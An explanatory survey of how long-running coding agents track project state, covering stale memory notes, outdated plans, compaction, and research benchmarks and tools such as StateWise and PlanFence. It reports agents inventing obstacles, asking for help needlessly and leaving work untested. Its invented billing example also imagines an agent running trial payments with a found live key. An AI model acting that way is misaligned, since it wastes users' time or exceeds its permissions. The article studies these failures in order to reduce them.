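# Stale plans, human-scale time estimates and needless requests for help in long-running coding agents

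## How a long-running coding agent keeps track of its work

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by running commands, editing files and reading the results in a loop. A person describes a task in ordinary language, such as repairing a failing test or moving a program to a new database, and the agent carries it out. Widely used examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Small tasks take seconds or minutes, but large ones can run for hours or days. During a long task, the agent has to judge the code as well as what state the project is in, how much work remains, who is able and allowed to do the next step, and whether to stop.

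Agents get these judgements wrong in recurring ways. They act on facts that are out of date, estimate weeks for work that they finish in minutes, ask people for things they could get themselves, and report obstacles that do not exist. They also make the opposite mistakes, continuing when only a person can decide or spending hours retrying something that cannot succeed.

Such mistakes do more damage as people leave agents alone for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the 99.9th percentile length of an uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of Codex users inside the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day, across several agents running in parallel.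 In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. But someone in charge of eight agents cannot watch any of them closely, so a wrong belief can shape hours of work before anybody notices it, and an unnecessary question can leave an agent idle overnight.

### The loop and the harness

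*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works internally. The program takes the user's request, adds instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends the whole text (the prompt) to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or, more often early in a task, a tool call, which is a request to do something such as list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

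Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives an example of this kind of run. An agent told to fix some failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each result affects what it does next.

Codex ends its turn with a message to the user whether it has finished the work, cannot continue, or needs to ask something like which database the user means. Its loop has no separate exit for a job that the agent has abandoned. Claude Code also has a tool for asking the user questions, so it can ask one through a tool call in the middle of the work.

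The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits. Anthropic's glossary gives an example: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." When the model seems to show poor judgement, the cause may be something the harness left out of the prompt or did not permit. Designers also build harnesses around their guesses about what a model cannot do alone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these guesses go out of date as models improve.

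Most current coding agents use reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they act or answer. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Codex feeds the reasoning back to the model along with the tool calls, so the model can continue a line of reasoning from one step to the next.

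### The context window and compaction

The model retains nothing of the project between calls. According to Bolin, Codex sends it the full history with each call: the instructions, the user's messages, the reasoning, every command and every result. That history has to fit into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the model's output also counts towards the limit. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn can fill the window.

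Codex adds new messages to the end of the history and leaves the earlier part of the prompt unchanged. This saves a good deal of money because the model's servers can reuse the computation they have already done on that part. When a setting changes mid-session, such as the folder in which the agent is working, the harness appends a message about the change and keeps the old one. The prompt is therefore a log of what was true at various moments, and the model has to work out what is true now. For example, if the agent reads a file and a colleague later edits it, the old version remains in the prompt. That version is now stale, meaning that it was correct when the agent read it but no longer matches the file.

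Harnesses correct for some of this. Claude Code, for example, adds a note to the conversation when a file the agent has read changes on disk. It adds no note when a server comes back up or a password arrives by email, because neither event changes such a file. Switching branches (parallel versions of the same code) causes a related problem. The agent then sees the new branch's files, but its conversation history may still describe files from the old one.

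When the history approaches the limit, the harness replaces it with a summary so that work can continue within the context window. This is called compaction. In early versions of Codex, the user triggered it by typing a command, and the written summary became the new starting point. Codex now does it automatically once the history passes a set length. The replacement includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's understanding of the original conversation. People cannot read that item, so it is hard to check what was preserved.

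Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Users can say what the summary should favour, but putting lasting rules in a separate file is safer.

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026), an account of eight months' work on one large project with Claude Code, reports that the agent resumes fluently after compaction, yet "the plan survives, the *why* does not". An agent that retains an instruction to avoid some library, but not the reason for it, cannot tell when that reason no longer applies.

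An agent can also get summaries from a subagent, a second copy of the model that works on part of the job in its own context window. The subagent might read forty files and return a report of a few paragraphs, which saves space in the main agent's context window. But if the report leaves out a doubt or a failed test, the main agent will not learn of it unless it checks for itself.

### Notes, to-do lists and memory files

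A new Claude Code session starts with an empty conversation. A user can reopen an old session with its history, but work that lasts for days usually spans several new sessions, so whatever the agent needs from earlier ones has to be in a file.

People write some of these files, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which holds a project's standing instructions and conventions. The harness loads it every session. The agent writes others, such as MEMORY.md, where Claude Code saves things it has learned, like the user's preferences. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, whichever limit comes first, load at the start of each session, so the agent won't see a correction on line 300 unless it opens the file and reads that far.

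To-do lists cover shorter stretches of work. Codex has a built-in tool that lets the model write and revise a plan as it works. The write-up of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2026) describes a more extensive setup for bigger jobs. A request such as "build a web browser" first becomes a list of features, each marked by whether it passes its tests, along with a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores the history of changes to the code. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, the agent repeatedly plans, edits, runs its tools, checks the results, repairs what failed and updates the status documents. If it skips that last update, the next session starts with outdated information about the project.

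Some of the files are easier to check than others. If a feature is wrongly marked as passing its tests, running the tests will show the error. A note such as "waiting for the design team" has no such test, and it can stay in a progress file for weeks after the team has replied.

Helwig's project shows how much an agent can depend on these files. The code ran to 633,000 lines, far more than any context window holds, and the last two months alone included 90 session boundaries. After every compaction, the agent began by reading an index with one line per memory and a marker for where work had stopped. When information conflicted, it gave priority to running code and live terminal output, then to facts it had established in the current session, then to documents and memories, and finally to what the model knew from training. The agent was supposed to reuse facts from the current session without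 rederiving them, but to verify claims from old documents before building on them. This is the operator's own account of a single project, with no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the rule helped. But the rule does address a real difficulty, because an agent has to recheck enough to keep up with the project's current state without rechecking so much that it makes no progress.

### Four judgements

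That difficulty arises in judging *what state the project is in*. An agent can check much of this directly by reading the files, looking at the recent changes and running the tests. But every check takes time and fills part of the context window, so the agent has to pick out the beliefs that are likely to be out of date and would do damage if they were.

To say *how much work remains*, the agent needs a sense of the amount of work and its own speed. The harness may offer little help with speed. In Bolin's example, the message describing the agent's surroundings gives the working folder and the shell but no date or time. An agent with a command line can look up the time, but it has to think of doing so. People still use the agent's estimate to decide whether to start a piece of work, whether to wait for it and what to drop.

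*Who can and may do the next step* depends partly on the agent's tools and partly on its permissions. Codex tells the model which folders it may write to, whether it has network access and when to ask before running a command. Claude Code has several permission modes. In manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions by risk) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the dangerous ones, and the user is not notified about the rest. A question the agent must ask under one setting can therefore be pointless under another. Some steps, such as choosing between two prices for a product, belong to people under any setting.

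The agent must also decide *whether to stop*. It should stop when the work is complete or when it meets a blocker, a condition that halts progress until someone or something outside the agent changes it. This decision depends on the other three, because an agent that is wrong about the project or its own permissions will see blockers that do not exist and overlook real ones.

### An invented example: the billing service

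In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to migrate its billing service to a new payment provider. The service calculates what customers owe and sends the invoices. The job takes three days. The agent has permission to edit the code, run the tests and call the staging server, a copy of the system where the team tests changes before customers see them.

On day one the agent writes a plan and finishes the first phase in three hours, running the tests as it goes. To try out payments, it needs a test key, a credential for the payment provider's practice system, where no real money moves. It asks the user for one and writes in its notes that it is waiting for the key. On day two the user saves the key in the project's settings while the agent is busy with other code. Nobody updates the notes, so when a new session begins on day three, the agent reads that it is still waiting for the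 key.

The agent leaves the payment code untested because the notes still list the key as missing. It has misjudged the state of the project. The note was right on day one, but a quick look at the settings would have shown that it was out of date.

The user asks how long the next phase, which is about as big as the first, will take. The agent answers two weeks. It has misjudged how long the work takes when an agent does it. Two weeks might have been a fair answer if the phase had included a ten-day review by the finance department.

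The agent then edits some invoice code and asks the user to run the tests. It ran the same tests on day one and still has permission to run them, so it has misjudged who is able and allowed to do the next step. The request would have been appropriate if the tests charged real credit cards and the user had said that only a person should run them.

Finally the agent calls the staging server, and the call fails. It reports that staging is down and ends its turn. The server was restarting, and it answered normally a minute later. The agent was right that the call had failed, but it should have tried again before stopping, because a second call could have shown that the server was working. The same report would have been useful after an hour of failed calls, if the agent had no permission to restart the machine.

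One mistake can also cause another. An outdated line in a file can lead an agent to believe the key is missing and ask the user for it again, which looks like a mistake about who should act. A different agent could fail on the same three days by doing too much. On day one, when it has no test key yet, it might find the company's live key in another folder and run its trial payments against real accounts. On day three, when the staging server really is down, it might keep retrying until morning without telling anyone.

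## Project notes and memories that are no longer true

In the billing example, the agent's note about the missing test key was a stale fact, correct when the agent wrote it but false once the user saved the key. Other errors can look the same to the user. If the agent had seen a message saying the key was there and compaction had then dropped that message, the agent would have forgotten a fact. If it had reported a key that nobody ever created, it would have made up a fact. And if the payment provider had changed its key format after the model's training ended, the agent wouldn't know the new format from training but could find it in the provider's current documentation.

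A stale fact is harder to catch than an invented one because it passes an ordinary source check. The agent can trace the note to a real session and request, but it also needs to know whether the project has changed since then.

### How a note goes stale

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes an outdated command in pyflow, a program that analyses code. The project's AGENTS.md file, the equivalent of CLAUDE.md for Codex and some other agents, gave the command for running a group of tests. The command worked until July 2026, when the maintainers moved the tests to another folder. They edited AGENTS.md twice after the move but did not update the command. Every agent that has opened the project since then has loaded a command for a folder that no longer exists.

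Most notes go stale in the same way. A person or an agent writes down a fact, and the project later changes, often because of someone who has never seen the note. Nobody connects the change with the note, so nobody marks it as outdated. An agent in a later session then loads the note, or finds it in a search, and treats it as current.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, observes that agents' memories are not connected to Git's history of the code. If a developer undoes a change, the old code comes back, but the agent keeps any notes it made from the newer version.

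Neglected notes are common. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the instruction and configuration files for AI tools had never changed after their first version. It also cites Treude and Baltes, who ran an automatic checker over 356 public repositories and found possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23%. The checker looks for names of things in the code, so it would miss an outdated note about a decision or a person.

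Compaction can remove the clues to a note's age. In the full history, an agent can see that it ran the tests before it edited a file, but a summary may keep only "all tests pass". Each later summary builds on the previous one, so after a few rounds an old result can appear beside a new one with nothing to show which is older.

### Why a search brings back the old value

An instruction file is short enough for the harness to load whole, but it has to search a larger memory and give the model the entries that best match the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Many systems find matches by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

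Similarity search works badly for updates. "The service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080" differ by one number, and a search for the port will find both. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared new statements with stored ones on 98 labelled pairs. Statements that contradicted the stored one had an average similarity of 0.81 to it, and statements that paraphrased it had an average of 0.80. A rule based only on similarity therefore can't distinguish an update from a repetition.

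*Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (Yadav, 2026) tested how often retrieval from memory leads a model to give an outdated value. Yadav started with 707 real problem reports from GitHub, each with its fix, and kept the 130 in which the fix changed a single identifiable value, such as a function's name or a version number. Each became a pair of sentences that differed only in that value. The memory system stored the old sentence, then the new one, and a small model (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) had to give the current value. Retrieval led to the old value in 36 to 38% of these forced answers, a figure cited in *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026), a paper on a memory system for coding agents.

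With ordinary retrieval, the model gave the old value 36.1% of the time. Having another model re-rank the search results made no real difference (37.7%). When the model was free to decline, it still gave the old value 26.2% of the time.

These numbers describe a memory store working alone, whereas a coding agent could also open the relevant file and read the version number. The sentences had no dates, and none of the methods Yadav compared simply added them. Results also depend heavily on the model. *TASK Memory* (2026) reports a similar test with keyword search, in which one 8-billion-parameter model gave the superseded value 53% of the time and another of the same size 14%. Yadav also makes MemStrata, the product that did best in the comparison. The 36 to 38% is good evidence that a model has to guess when notes are undated, but it doesn't measure how often coding agents make this mistake.

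### Noticing the change and acting on it

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the right fact when they have both the old one and the new one. In each of its 400 scenarios about everyday life, a later remark makes an earlier one untrue without contradicting it outright. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user lives in Seattle, and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change to one fact makes another untrue, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg and the model has to infer that the cycling has stopped. The researchers placed both remarks in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long.

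Each scenario had three queries, for 1,200 in all. The first was a direct question about whether the old fact still held (does the user still cycle to work?). The second was based on the false premise that it did, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan. The third was an ordinary request, such as for help planning the week's commute, that mentioned neither fact but depended on the new one. Another model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240.

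The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In each pair, the left number is for changes to the same fact and the right number is for knock-on changes.

| Model | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 41.0 / 25.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42.0 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
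| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 20.5 / 9.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 5.0 | 8.0 / 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.5 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 | 2.6 |

A model that notices an outdated memory may still act on it. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of the changes to a single fact when asked directly, but took only 39% into account when handling ordinary requests. Gemini-3.1-pro recognised 92%, but still went along with the false premise in 70% of cases. Asking an agent whether its notes are current therefore doesn't reliably show whether it will act on outdated ones.

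Adding a memory system did not help much. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems the researchers tried, scored 17.8%. It retrieved the relevant new entry for 77.5% of the direct questions and false premises, but it also retrieved the old entry and usually ranked it higher. When new information came in, LightMem marked only 3.3% of the old entries it had matched with new ones as needing an update.

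STALE tests memory about people. A coding agent has one important advantage, which is that it can often check whether a memory is still true. It can run a command to see whether a test key is in the settings, but not to see whether a user's leg has healed. Other features of the test have counterparts in software. A move to a new payment provider can invalidate a note about how often to retry failed payments, even if nobody mentions retries. Users also build outdated premises into their requests ("since we still don't have the key, work on the invoices"). The scores don't carry over to coding agents, particularly since the models tested date from early 2026 or before.

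The gap between noticing and acting does appear in code, and with newer models. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might ask for messages to be output with print while every module used Python's logging system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project, and 90.1% of their choices followed the file. Claude Code told the user about the conflict in all but one of its 80 runs, yet 86% of its choices in those runs matched the file. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's own tests then failed.

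Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness presenting the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that malicious text in a web page or file cannot take control of an agent. Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The sentence gave existing code precedence and asked the agent to report any conflict.

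The sentence takes almost no effort to add, but nothing in these projects showed the agent that the file was older than the code. A team that has just adopted a new convention will have the same mismatch, and in that case the agent should follow the file. With the added sentence, the agent would keep writing in the old style, although its report of the conflict would at least give the team a chance to notice.

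The harm a stale note does depends partly on whether the project exposes the error. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three stale lines from real projects and had agents fix bugs in 732 runs, with each line left stale, corrected or removed. Agents ran pyflow's obsolete test command in 78 of 80 runs. They still fixed nearly every bug, because the missing folder soon revealed the problem. With the stale command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made roughly two more tool calls per run (about a third more) than with the corrected one. More worryingly, in 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the repair ran no tests, and sometimes the shell still reported success. No agent corrected the file, so the next session would start with the same bad line. A stale note that a key is missing can do more damage than a wrong path, because an agent that believes the note has no reason to try the step that would disprove it.

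### Correct notes that the agent ignores

Accurate notes aren't enough if the agent doesn't use them. Early in Helwig's eight-month project, the agent proposed in three sessions in a row to build a subsystem that already existed, unused, in the code. Each time, it had the correct design documents in its context.

Helwig sorts the project's memory failures into four kinds. Compaction loses knowledge, chiefly the reasons behind decisions. The agent repeats work, as it did with the subsystem. Too much retrieved material degrades the context, because people, and perhaps models, learn to skim it. Finally, the memory system can fail unnoticed, for example when its search index stops updating and everyone keeps trusting the results, even as they become more out of date.

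A controlled test found something similar to the repeated proposals. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes tasks whose requirements arrive over several turns, so that agents could reuse code from earlier turns. Agents with the full source of that code in context duplicated more of it (70.7% on the benchmark's measure) than agents with a memory of its interfaces (46.7%). Both solved about as many tasks, so the duplication did not show up in the task results.

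Helwig responded by adding automatic "do not rebuild" warnings and an inventory of existing subsystems that the agent must consult before proposing a new one. The repeated proposals stopped, but Helwig introduced both measures together, so it is impossible to tell which helped. A separate check at the start of each session tests eleven parts of the memory system and reports any that have failed.

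Warnings take up attention, and an early version of the one for outdated claims appeared on roughly four in five prompts that involved building, investigating or deciding something. After Helwig tightened the conditions, the system issued warnings on only 3 of 14 such prompts in ten days, and Helwig judged all three relevant. Someone also has to review the records, and only 59 of the 154 decisions that the system captured automatically were kept. Helwig did not measure the time or tokens that the warnings and review take.

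The case study covers a single project and has no comparison group. The models also improved during those eight months, and the agent helped to build the system, run it and draft the paper. The repeated proposals are a well-described example of what can happen, but they don't show how often it does.

### Retiring the old note

The obvious fix for a stale note is to mark it as superseded when the new fact arrives. Yadav's MemStrata does this with a fixed rule. It splits each fact into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "service", "runs on port" and "8000". If a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system closes the old entry, which stays in the history but no longer appears in searches. In the GitHub test, this reduced the share of answers that gave the old value to under 2.5%. Searches took about 2 seconds, the same as ordinary retrieval, compared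 with 18 seconds with re-ranking.

The rule works only for facts that fit this form, and about 82% of the GitHub fixes did not. An early version ignored capitalization and punctuation when comparing values, so it treated a change from "/API" to "/api" as a repetition and kept the old entry. Another version, which also merged similar notes to save space, was 62% accurate on project facts that had not changed, compared with 86% for ordinary retrieval.

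Automatic rules can also retire facts that are still true. *TASK Memory* reports a test where many notes shared a subject, and matching on the subject alone wrongly retired 47% of them. *Ground Truth First* (2026), an evaluation of memory for agents in general, describes a system that filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health and replaced it when the user caught a cold. A coding agent could similarly lose its note of a project's usual port if a developer changed the port for one afternoon of debugging.

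Malo and Qiu's PROJECTMEM relies on whoever records a new decision to name the earlier one it replaces, rather than guessing. The replaced decision stays in an append-only log but is left out of the summary that agents read. For three months, the agents' instructions did not mention this option, and only 9 of 390 decisions named a predecessor. In the 17 days after Malo and Qiu added it to the instructions, 4 of 119 did. They don't know how many decisions actually reversed an earlier one, so they can't calculate a failure rate from these figures, but one user complained of summaries full of contradictory decisions. The summaries also grow. In a project with 101 standing decisions, the summary reached about 30,000 tokens, which an agent would have to read at the start of each session.

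Chao and colleagues built a prototype called CUPMem in response to their results. Whenever new information arrives, a model decides whether to keep each related memory, replace it, or archive it as stale. If the old fact is no longer safe to use but the new one is unclear, the system marks the current value as unknown. It also searches related areas of the user's life, so news of an injury prompts it to reconsider memories of the user's commute. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

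That costs about $0.37 per scenario, against $0.02 for LightMem. The gain was also uneven. CUPMem answered about 90% of direct questions correctly, but only 32% of ordinary requests after a change to a single fact and 43% after a knock-on change. It relies on a fixed list of categories, such as health and transport, so a version for software would need its own list.

Coding agents can also tie each memory to the files it describes. *MemTrace* (2026) follows a run in which the system linked a memory to a test file early on. About 16,000 steps later the file changed, and the system recorded that the change invalidated 15 pieces of stored evidence. This method catches changes inside the repository but misses news that doesn't change a file, such as a reply from the design team.

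### Checking records before an action

An agent can check the few notes that matter to its next action instead of keeping every note up to date. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) began with 100 real coding sessions. A model picked out 60 possible cases in which old information had led to a failure, a correction from the user or an unsafe change. The researchers checked the order of events and kept 40, which they still treat as candidates. Most of the 40 come from one family of agents.

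They then built 150 test cases in which they could alter a single record in the agent's memory. With the correct record, the agent handled 80.7% of cases correctly and took no unsafe actions. With a wrong one, it handled 38.7% correctly and took unsafe actions in 42.7%. Deleting the record made the agent safer than the wrong one did, but it still handled only 45.3% correctly because it lacked information it needed.

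StateWise intervenes when the agent proposes an action that would change something. Suppose the agent wants to overwrite the history of a shared branch, and its notes list the branch as unprotected. StateWise removes or alters that note and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the decision depends on the note, so StateWise checks the branch's actual settings without changing them. For something that no command can reveal, such as what the developer wants, it asks a specific question. It writes the correction into the agent's memory, keeps the old value on record, and has the agent plan again. Finally, it compares the new action with the corrected facts and the agent's permissions. In this example, the agent opens a request for review instead of overwriting the branch.

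StateWise raised correct outcomes to 93.3% when the records were wrong, with no unsafe actions. That is better than the agent managed with correct records, so some of the gain must come from the extra checking and planning rather than from correcting the error. The corrections also lasted. Across 32 four-task sequences, the agent got every later task right in 90.6% of them, compared with none when the wrong record stayed in place.

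Telling the agent to look at the current state of the project helped far less. In a separate set of 150 cases, an agent with that instruction handled only 42% correctly, against 88.7% for StateWise, even though it refreshed its information in 105 of them. An agent that looks at current facts may still miss the record its decision depends on, or fail to revise a plan already built on outdated information.

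StateWise needs at least one extra round of planning for each suspect note, and someone has to set up a way to check each kind of fact. The tests used one faulty record at a time and simulated the developers' answers. The procedure also starts with a proposed action, so it may never run when a stale note leads an agent to do nothing, as the note about the missing key did in the billing example.

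## Plans built on facts that have since changed

Correcting an outdated note doesn't correct the plans an agent made from it. In the billing example, suppose the agent responds to the missing test key by adding "build a fake payment service to test against" to its to-do list. The user then supplies the key and the agent updates its notes, but it may still build the fake service because that is the next item on the list.

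*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) illustrates the problem with several agents that share a memory. A planning agent reads version 3 of a requirement and stores a plan to ship an order. A cancellation then creates version 4 of the requirement, but nobody replaces the plan. An executor agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirement, follows the plan and ships the cancelled order.

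Checking the executor's memory for stale facts would not reveal the problem. The executor has the newest requirement and the newest plan, but that plan was based on version 3 of the requirement, which the executor may never have seen.

### Two ways of being current

Chen and colleagues compare three versions of each fact *x* that an action *a* depends on:

- Fₐ(x) is the version the plan used.
- Cₐ(x) is the version the executor holds.
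- H(x) is the version that the fact's owner has now. The owner is the one agent or system that may change the fact.

An action is observation-current if Cₐ(x) = H(x) for every fact it depends on, which means that the executor's own copies are up to date. It is derivation-current if Fₐ(x) = H(x) for every such fact, which means that the facts behind the plan are still up to date. An action can be either one without the other:

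| Situation | Plan used (Fₐ) | Executor holds (Cₐ) | Owner has (H) | Observation-current? | Derivation-current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executor reads the cancellation but has the old shipping plan | version 3 | version 4 | version 4 | yes | no |
| The executor receives a new plan but has the old requirement | version 4 | version 3 | version 4 | no | yes |

In the second situation, the plan is right and the executor's copy of the requirement is wrong. The executor may "correct" the plan to match its copy and ship the order after all.

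### How PlanFence checks a plan

Chen and colleagues built PlanFence to catch both kinds of mismatch. It runs just before a protected action, meaning one that the application holds back until it passes a check.

The check relies on links stored with each plan. Each fact or plan in the shared memory is a record with a permanent ID, and a change creates a new record with a new ID. When the planner stores a plan, the application attaches the IDs of the records the planner worked from, which are called the plan's parent links. The shipping plan links to version 3 of the requirement, and it still does after version 4 arrives.

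When the executor is ready to ship, PlanFence records which version of each declared input the executor holds. It then follows the plan's parent links back to the declared inputs. For example, if the plan came from a review based on version 3 of the requirement, PlanFence passes through the review and stops at version 3. The input versions it finds form the *dependency frontier*, which provides the values of Fₐ. PlanFence blocks the action if a record it needs is missing or if two paths lead to different versions of the same input.

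Next, PlanFence checks the current version of each input with its owner. The action goes ahead if the plan's version, the executor's version and the owner's version all match. If the executor's copy is out of date, PlanFence fetches the new one. After any mismatch, PlanFence also sends the task back to the model for one new plan, based on the refreshed facts and linked to them. It checks the new plan the same way and blocks the action if it finds another mismatch.

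This works only if the application records and declares the right inputs. Suppose the shipping plan also relied on the customer's address, but nobody declared it as an input. The customer could move and PlanFence would still let the order go to the old address. PlanFence does not ask the model which facts it relied on, so the application has to log the records it gave the model.

PlanFence also assumes that owners report their versions honestly and that old records remain available for as long as a plan depends on them. It can't stop an input from changing after the check. In one trial, an input changed about 9 milliseconds after the owner's answer arrived, just before the action took effect. A plan can also be wrong even when it is current. In a control test with no input changes, 2 of 30 recorded decisions were mistaken.

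### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues first tested whether S-Bus, an existing checker, could catch outdated plans if it had the right information. S-Bus logs what an agent reads during a session and checks whether any of it has changed. The test replayed 30 recorded model decisions. When one session both made the plan and acted on it, S-Bus detected the changed requirement in all 30 trials. When a later session inherited the plan and read only the new requirement, S-Bus missed the change in all 30. The researchers then gave S-Bus the versions of the inputs that the inherited plan was based on, and it detected the change in every trial. PlanFence, which got those versions from the parent links, detected the change in 29 trials, and the remaining trial timed out during start-up.

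They then ran 30 live workflows with five agents each, covering reservations, order fulfilment and software deployment. The requirement changed once, after planning and before the protected action. PlanFence completed all 30 tasks correctly, as did a system that kept the same records in one central store. A third system, which refreshed the executor's memory but never checked the plan, failed all 30.

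That last result makes refreshing look worse than it is, because the executor chose its action before the refresh. In a later set of 30 runs, the executor received the new requirement before choosing and took the correct action in 28. All 30 tasks still failed, because a later auditing agent had the old requirement and undid the executor's work. PlanFence avoided this by also passing the checked requirement to the auditor. For a single agent doing a simple task, rereading the facts before deciding may provide most of the benefit.

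The paper's evidence that the problem arises without an inserted change comes from 30 earlier, exploratory runs with no plan checking. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to count the executors that held an outdated requirement, and had set a threshold of 15. They found only 3, so the test failed. After looking at the runs, they defined a new measure and counted 15 executors that held the new requirement but acted on a plan made from the old one. They do not claim that this meets the original threshold, and they treat the count as motivation for the later experiments.

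In 25 runs, the executor had the new requirement but an outdated plan. It chose the wrong action in 15 of them and the correct one in 10. When the later experiment guaranteed that the executor saw the new requirement before choosing, it got only 2 of 30 runs wrong. That experiment also offered the executor both the old action and up-to-date alternatives, which may have helped. So an agent can have current facts and still follow an outdated plan, but how often it does so seems to depend heavily on the setup.

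### Coding agents when the project changes

None of these experiments involved writing code, and all the live agents used a single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with its reasoning switched off. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding-agent systems. It saved each agent's state partway through a task and continued from that point twice, once with nothing changed and once with a relevant change, such as a colleague's edit, an expired session or a revised goal.

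Every system did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones. Outdated plans are only one possible reason, since an agent could also fail by deleting a colleague's work or skipping a required check.

One group of scenarios gave agents a result, such as a test report, that described an earlier state of the project. All 17 systems scored zero on these. But an agent earned credit only if it succeeded both with and without the change, or finished before the change arrived. Huang and colleagues published full details for only two of these scenarios, and in each, GPT-5.6 Sol failed both with and without the change, so the zeros don't show how much harm the outdated results did.

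Huang and colleagues also ran a follow-up test of five systems that is more relevant to plans. They first told the agent that something had changed, then also let it read the current state, and finally also removed the conversation from before the change. Removing the old conversation raised scores the most in four of the five systems. This suggests that earlier reasoning and plans can keep influencing an agent after it has seen the new facts, although the old conversation contained much else besides plans. Even with all three aids, the systems scored only 11 to 18%.

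Old requirements seem to do less harm when the agent hasn't yet acted on them. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed agents the full history of a requirement before they started work. Agents succeeded 78.8% of the time when the history stated only the final requirement, 81.1% when it included an earlier requirement that a later one replaced, and 80.3% when it included a cancelled one. Of 100 sets in which the agent succeeded when shown only the final requirement, 35 included a failure with at least one equivalent history. But repeating the requirement led to more of these failures than including a replaced or cancelled one, and some would have happened by chance.

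*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of change. While an agent was fixing a bug, a simulated user edited the relevant code in a way that conflicted with the fix, and sent a message about the edit. The average success rate of nine models fell by 7.7 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost only 1.8 and 1.3 points. The goal stayed the same, so the agent was right to keep pursuing it. The strong models' results therefore don't show that they would abandon a plan whose goal had changed.

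### A to-do list with recorded inputs

A single coding agent can face the same problem when it returns to its own to-do list. In the billing project, suppose the requirements file initially says that the old payment provider must remain available as a backup. The agent adds three items to its list: connect the new provider, build a switch between the two providers, and test the switch. It finishes the first two. The user then edits the file to say that the company is dropping the old provider. In the next session, the agent reads both the file and the list, sees "test the switch" as the next item, and starts writing tests for a switch that is no longer needed.

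Like the later session in the S-Bus test, the new session has the list and the current requirement but no record of the requirement the list was based on. The words "test the switch" don't mention the backup rule either. Helwig observed that compaction can also preserve a plan without the reasons for it.

A harness could apply the PlanFence idea by storing a record of each list item's inputs alongside it. Git gives every version of a file an identifier calculated from its contents, so the harness could store the requirements file's identifier with the item. Before the agent starts the item, the harness would compare that identifier with the current one. If they differed, the agent would reread the file, revise the remaining items and anything else in the list based on the old requirements, such as a time estimate, and record the new identifier. Chen and colleagues did not test this use.

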